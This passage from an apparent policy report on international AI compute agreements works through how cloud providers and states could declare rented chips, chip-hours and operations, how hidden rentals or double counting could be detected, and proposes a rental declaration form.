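The sum should also count the chips of each model separately rather than add up their TPP. Otherwise, a provider with 400 B200s could declare 910 H100s instead, and the total would still come to 14.4 million TPP.

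Resale can make the declared total too large by counting the same chip more than once, so the account should list each chip only under the last company in the resale chain, as Epoch AI's dataset of users does.

### Chip-hours over a period

Over a period, the corresponding balance is:

rented + own use + idle = installed chips × hours − downtime

The chip-hours attributed to the tenant and the provider, plus idle time and downtime, should equal the site's total chip-hours. Downtime covers chips that are broken or under maintenance and is counted separately from idle time. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the site's 1,000 H100s have 2,160,000 chip-hours. Subtracting 43,200 for the 20 broken chips leaves 2,116,800. The tenant accounts for 1,512,000 of these, the provider for 432,000 and idle chips for 172,800.

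Suppose the provider secretly rents out 80 of the idle chips for 60 days. It has to account for those 115,200 chip-hours, and the easiest way is to record them as idle. A verifier therefore needs as much evidence for idle time and downtime as for rentals.

Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the equipment that powers each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect them. The meters would measure only active hours, which should never exceed rented hours plus own use, or 1,944,000 in the example. If the meters recorded 2,000,000, at least 56,000 chip-hours would be missing from the declaration.

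However, the site's total might not expose the secret rental. If the declared tenant left its chips unused for a tenth of the time, the true number of active hours would be about 1,908,000 even with the secret rental included, which is still below 1,944,000. The verifier would have to compare the meters with the assignment records server by server, which would show that supposedly idle machines were drawing full power.

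A provider can also balance its account while naming the wrong customers. If it swaps the names of two customers renting the same number of H100s, every total stays the same. Detecting this requires evidence from the customers, such as their own declarations.

The same percentage error can be acceptable at a small site and dangerous at a large one. At a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the chip-hours in 90 days is 2.16 million. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. A run at that limit takes about 702,000 H100-hours, which is a third of what a 1,000-chip site can supply in 90 days and would be hard to explain as a rounding error. Scientific computing grids, whose members have little reason to cheat, have found differences of 5% between two records of the same work.

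Tolerances should therefore be set as a number of chip-hours, not a percentage. This fits Scher and Thiergart's test of whether the unexplained remainder is large enough for a violation. The verifier would also have to add up the remainders from different sites, because a hundred sites with 10,000 unexplained H100-hours each have a million in total, which is more than enough for a prohibited run.

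### Operations and their ceiling

For operations, the hardware inventory gives only an upper limit:

rented + own use ≤ installed chips × peak speed × seconds

The 1,000 H100s could theoretically perform 7.7 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations in 90 days. If the provider and its tenant declare 3.0 × 10²⁴, the gap may be due to chips sitting idle or waiting for data, or to a concealed training run. At this site, the difference between 35% and 50% utilisation, both normal for well-tuned workloads, is 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the MIRI limit for an entire training run.

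A declared total above the ceiling would prove that something was wrong, but the ceiling depends on the number format and doubles if the tenant uses 8-bit numbers. The MIRI draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full. A verifier would need to use the higher ceiling to avoid accusing an honest tenant, which would make false declarations harder to detect.

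Baker and colleagues describe ways to make the comparison stricter. One converts the declared operations back into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The verifier assumes high utilisation so that a tenant can't hide a second job by claiming that its first was inefficient. Suppose it assumes 50%, and the tenant with 700 H100s honestly declares a workload that ran at 40%. The declaration then accounts for only 1,209,600 of the tenant's 1,512,000 chip-hours. At 20% utilisation, the average that NVIDIA found in a review of its own clusters, more than 900,000 chip-hours would be unaccounted for.

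To avoid such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that operators can achieve in practice and helping them reach it. That might work with a few large AI developers, but a cloud provider with thousands of tenants can hardly tune all their software.

Another method estimates the operations that the chips performed from their power use and other measurements. This estimate includes calculations that the chips repeat to save memory, so it can exceed the declared figure. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra 5 × 10²⁴ could equally have come from five undeclared runs at the MIRI limit. The strictest remedy that Baker and colleagues consider is to forbid repeated calculations, which they expect would make training substantially less efficient.

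### Replacing 700 H100s with 333 B200s

Suppose the tenant with 700 H100s switches to 333 B200s for the next 90 days. The H100's speed and TPP are those given in the MIRI draft. Based on NVIDIA's published figures, the B200 has a TPP of 36,000, which corresponds to 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

| 90-day rental | 700 H100s | 333 B200s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chip-hours | 1,512,000 | 719,280 | −52% |
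| Capacity (million TPP) | 11.1 | 12.0 | +8% |
| 16-bit operations at 40% utilisation | 2.15 × 10²⁴ | 2.33 × 10²⁴ | +8% |
| Chip-hours converted to H100-hours | 1,512,000 | 1,636,000 | +8% |

A verifier who received only raw chip-hours would conclude that the tenant had cut its computing by half, when it had increased it slightly. The simplest remedy is to record the hours by chip model. The tenant's declaration would then change from 1,512,000 H100-hours to 719,280 B200-hours, and the verifier would know to compare the chips before concluding that computing had fallen.

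Applying a fixed conversion factor also removes the apparent fall. The B200's 16-bit speed is 2.275 times the H100's, which gives the 1,636,000 H100-hours in the last row. Epoch AI's factor of 2.53, based on 8-bit speed and the version of the B200 in NVIDIA's GB200 racks, would give about 1.82 million. The parties to an agreement would have to choose one factor and apply it to everyone.

If the tenant switched halfway through the 90 days, it would use 756,000 H100-hours and 359,640 B200-hours. Adding them gives 1,115,640 chip-hours, the same as renting about 517 H100s for the whole period. A verifier would not find those 517 chips, but could check each of the two original figures against the inventory.

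The provider also has to account for the H100s that the tenant gives up. The next table shows how its account might look for the 90 days after the switch if the site also has 400 B200s.

| Chip-hours | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented to the tenant that switched | 0 | 719,280 |
| Rented to others | 1,620,000 | 0 |
| Provider's own use | 324,000 | 108,000 |
| Idle | 172,800 | 19,440 |
| Downtime | 43,200 | 17,280 |
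| Installed chips × 2,160 hours | 2,160,000 | 864,000 |

Other customers now rent 750 H100s, so the verifier should be able to find new rentals that add up to 750. If the provider had instead listed the 700 returned chips as idle, the electricity meters should show a large drop in power use.

### When two states declare the same rental

The state that hosts the data centre and the tenant's home state may both want to declare a rental. Suppose companies in state A use 100,000 H100s at home and rent another 10,000 in state B, which has 50,000 in total. The two states have 150,000 chips between them. If A declares everything its companies use and B declares everything on its territory, the declarations add up to 160,000. Over 90 days, this double counting adds 21.6 million chip-hours to the declared total.

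Omitting the rented chips is more dangerous than counting them twice. If each state leaves the rented chips for the other to declare, the total drops to 140,000 and 10,000 chips go uncounted. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, about thirty times the MIRI limit.

Both states should therefore declare the rental, but only the host state's entry should count towards the total. The verifier would use the tenant state's entry to check the host state's. If the agreement also limits how much each state may use, it has to specify whose allowance the rental counts against. The natural choice is the host state for a limit on hardware and the tenant state for a limit on computing.

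Existing proposals would produce duplicate reports of the same rental. Under the MIRI draft, state A would have to report a training run above 10²² operations by one of its companies, even if the chips were in state B. The data centre's operator in B might have to declare the same workload. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes that the custodians of AI hardware report their computation both to agencies in their home countries and to an international office. The hardware would later report directly to that office too. If the provider is based in a third country, that country's government may also receive a report. Without a shared reference number, the international office could not easily tell whether several reports described the same rental.

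The check also depends on which states have joined the agreement.

| Host state | Tenant's state | Declarations available |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Member | Hardware inventory and both entries for the rental |
| Member | Non-member | Hardware inventory and the host's entry |
| Non-member | Member | The tenant state's entry only |
| Non-member | Non-member | None |

Rentals from non-members are the hardest to check, because there is no inventory to compare them with. Baker and colleagues therefore think an agreement needs commitments from every state that hosts large amounts of AI compute.

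A tenant's declaration can also reveal hardware that a host left out. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container. If a company in A declares a rental at a site that B never listed, the verifier knows where to look. This won't catch companies that cooperate to hide a site, but a host can't conceal a site used by foreign customers without their help.

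If both entries exist but disagree, someone has to work out which is wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported the problem. A cloud provider or host government should notice a violation on its own chips before an international inspector does. If it reports the tenant, the tenant is probably to blame, and if it stays silent, it may be complicit. This inference is reasonable for a large training run but less so for a missing week in a billing record, which an honest provider could overlook.

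### What a rental declaration should contain

The following form, also an original sketch, uses the rental of 333 B200s as an example. Both the provider and the tenant would fill it in.

| Field | Example | What a verifier can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | One number for both parties | Whether two entries describe the same rental |
| Host state and site | State B, site 12 | Whether the site is in the inventory |
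| Provider, and the chips' owner if different | Two company names | Whether a resold chip appears twice |
| Tenant, ultimate parent and parent's home state | Company and parent in state A | Whether one customer has split its rentals, and which state must file the second entry |
| Chip model and version | B200, HGX | Peak speed and TPP |
| Serial numbers | A list of 333 | Whether a chip is in two rentals at once |
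| Start, end and every change in the number of chips | 1 January to 31 March 2027, no changes | Capacity at any moment |
| Chip-hours by model | 719,280 B200-hours | The balance over the period |
| Highest capacity | 12.0 million TPP | Compliance with a capacity limit |
| Operations, if required | 2.33 × 10²⁴, 16-bit, 40% utilisation (assumed) | Whether the total is below the ceiling |

The provider would add a summary for each site, listing the installed chips, the provider's own use, idle time and downtime for each chip model. Tenants have no access to this information, so the verifier would need inspections and meters to check it.

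Most of the form comes from records that a provider already needs for billing. A verifier can calculate the chip-hours and highest capacity from the serial numbers and times, so those two fields are mainly useful for catching mistakes. Only the operations field requires information about the tenant's work, and an agreement that limits only capacity or chip-hours could omit it.

Filling in the form for every student who rents one chip for an afternoon would be excessive, so providers could combine small customers into one line per chip model, as long as their hours remain in the total. The cut-off for combining customers has to be low enough that a developer can't hide a large run among many small accounts. About 325 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach the MIRI limit in 90 days, so a cut-off of 1,000 chips would be far too high for that treaty.

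Each update should cover every rental since the last one, including those that ended before the filing date. Otherwise it would miss a tenant who rented those 325 chips and finished training between two updates.

The completed forms would still be commercially sensitive, but they would contain no code, data or model weights, which Baker and colleagues consider the most sensitive part of a declaration of use. States that don't want to share customer lists could compare their entries on a computer that both sides have secured and that outputs only the reference numbers of rentals that don't match.
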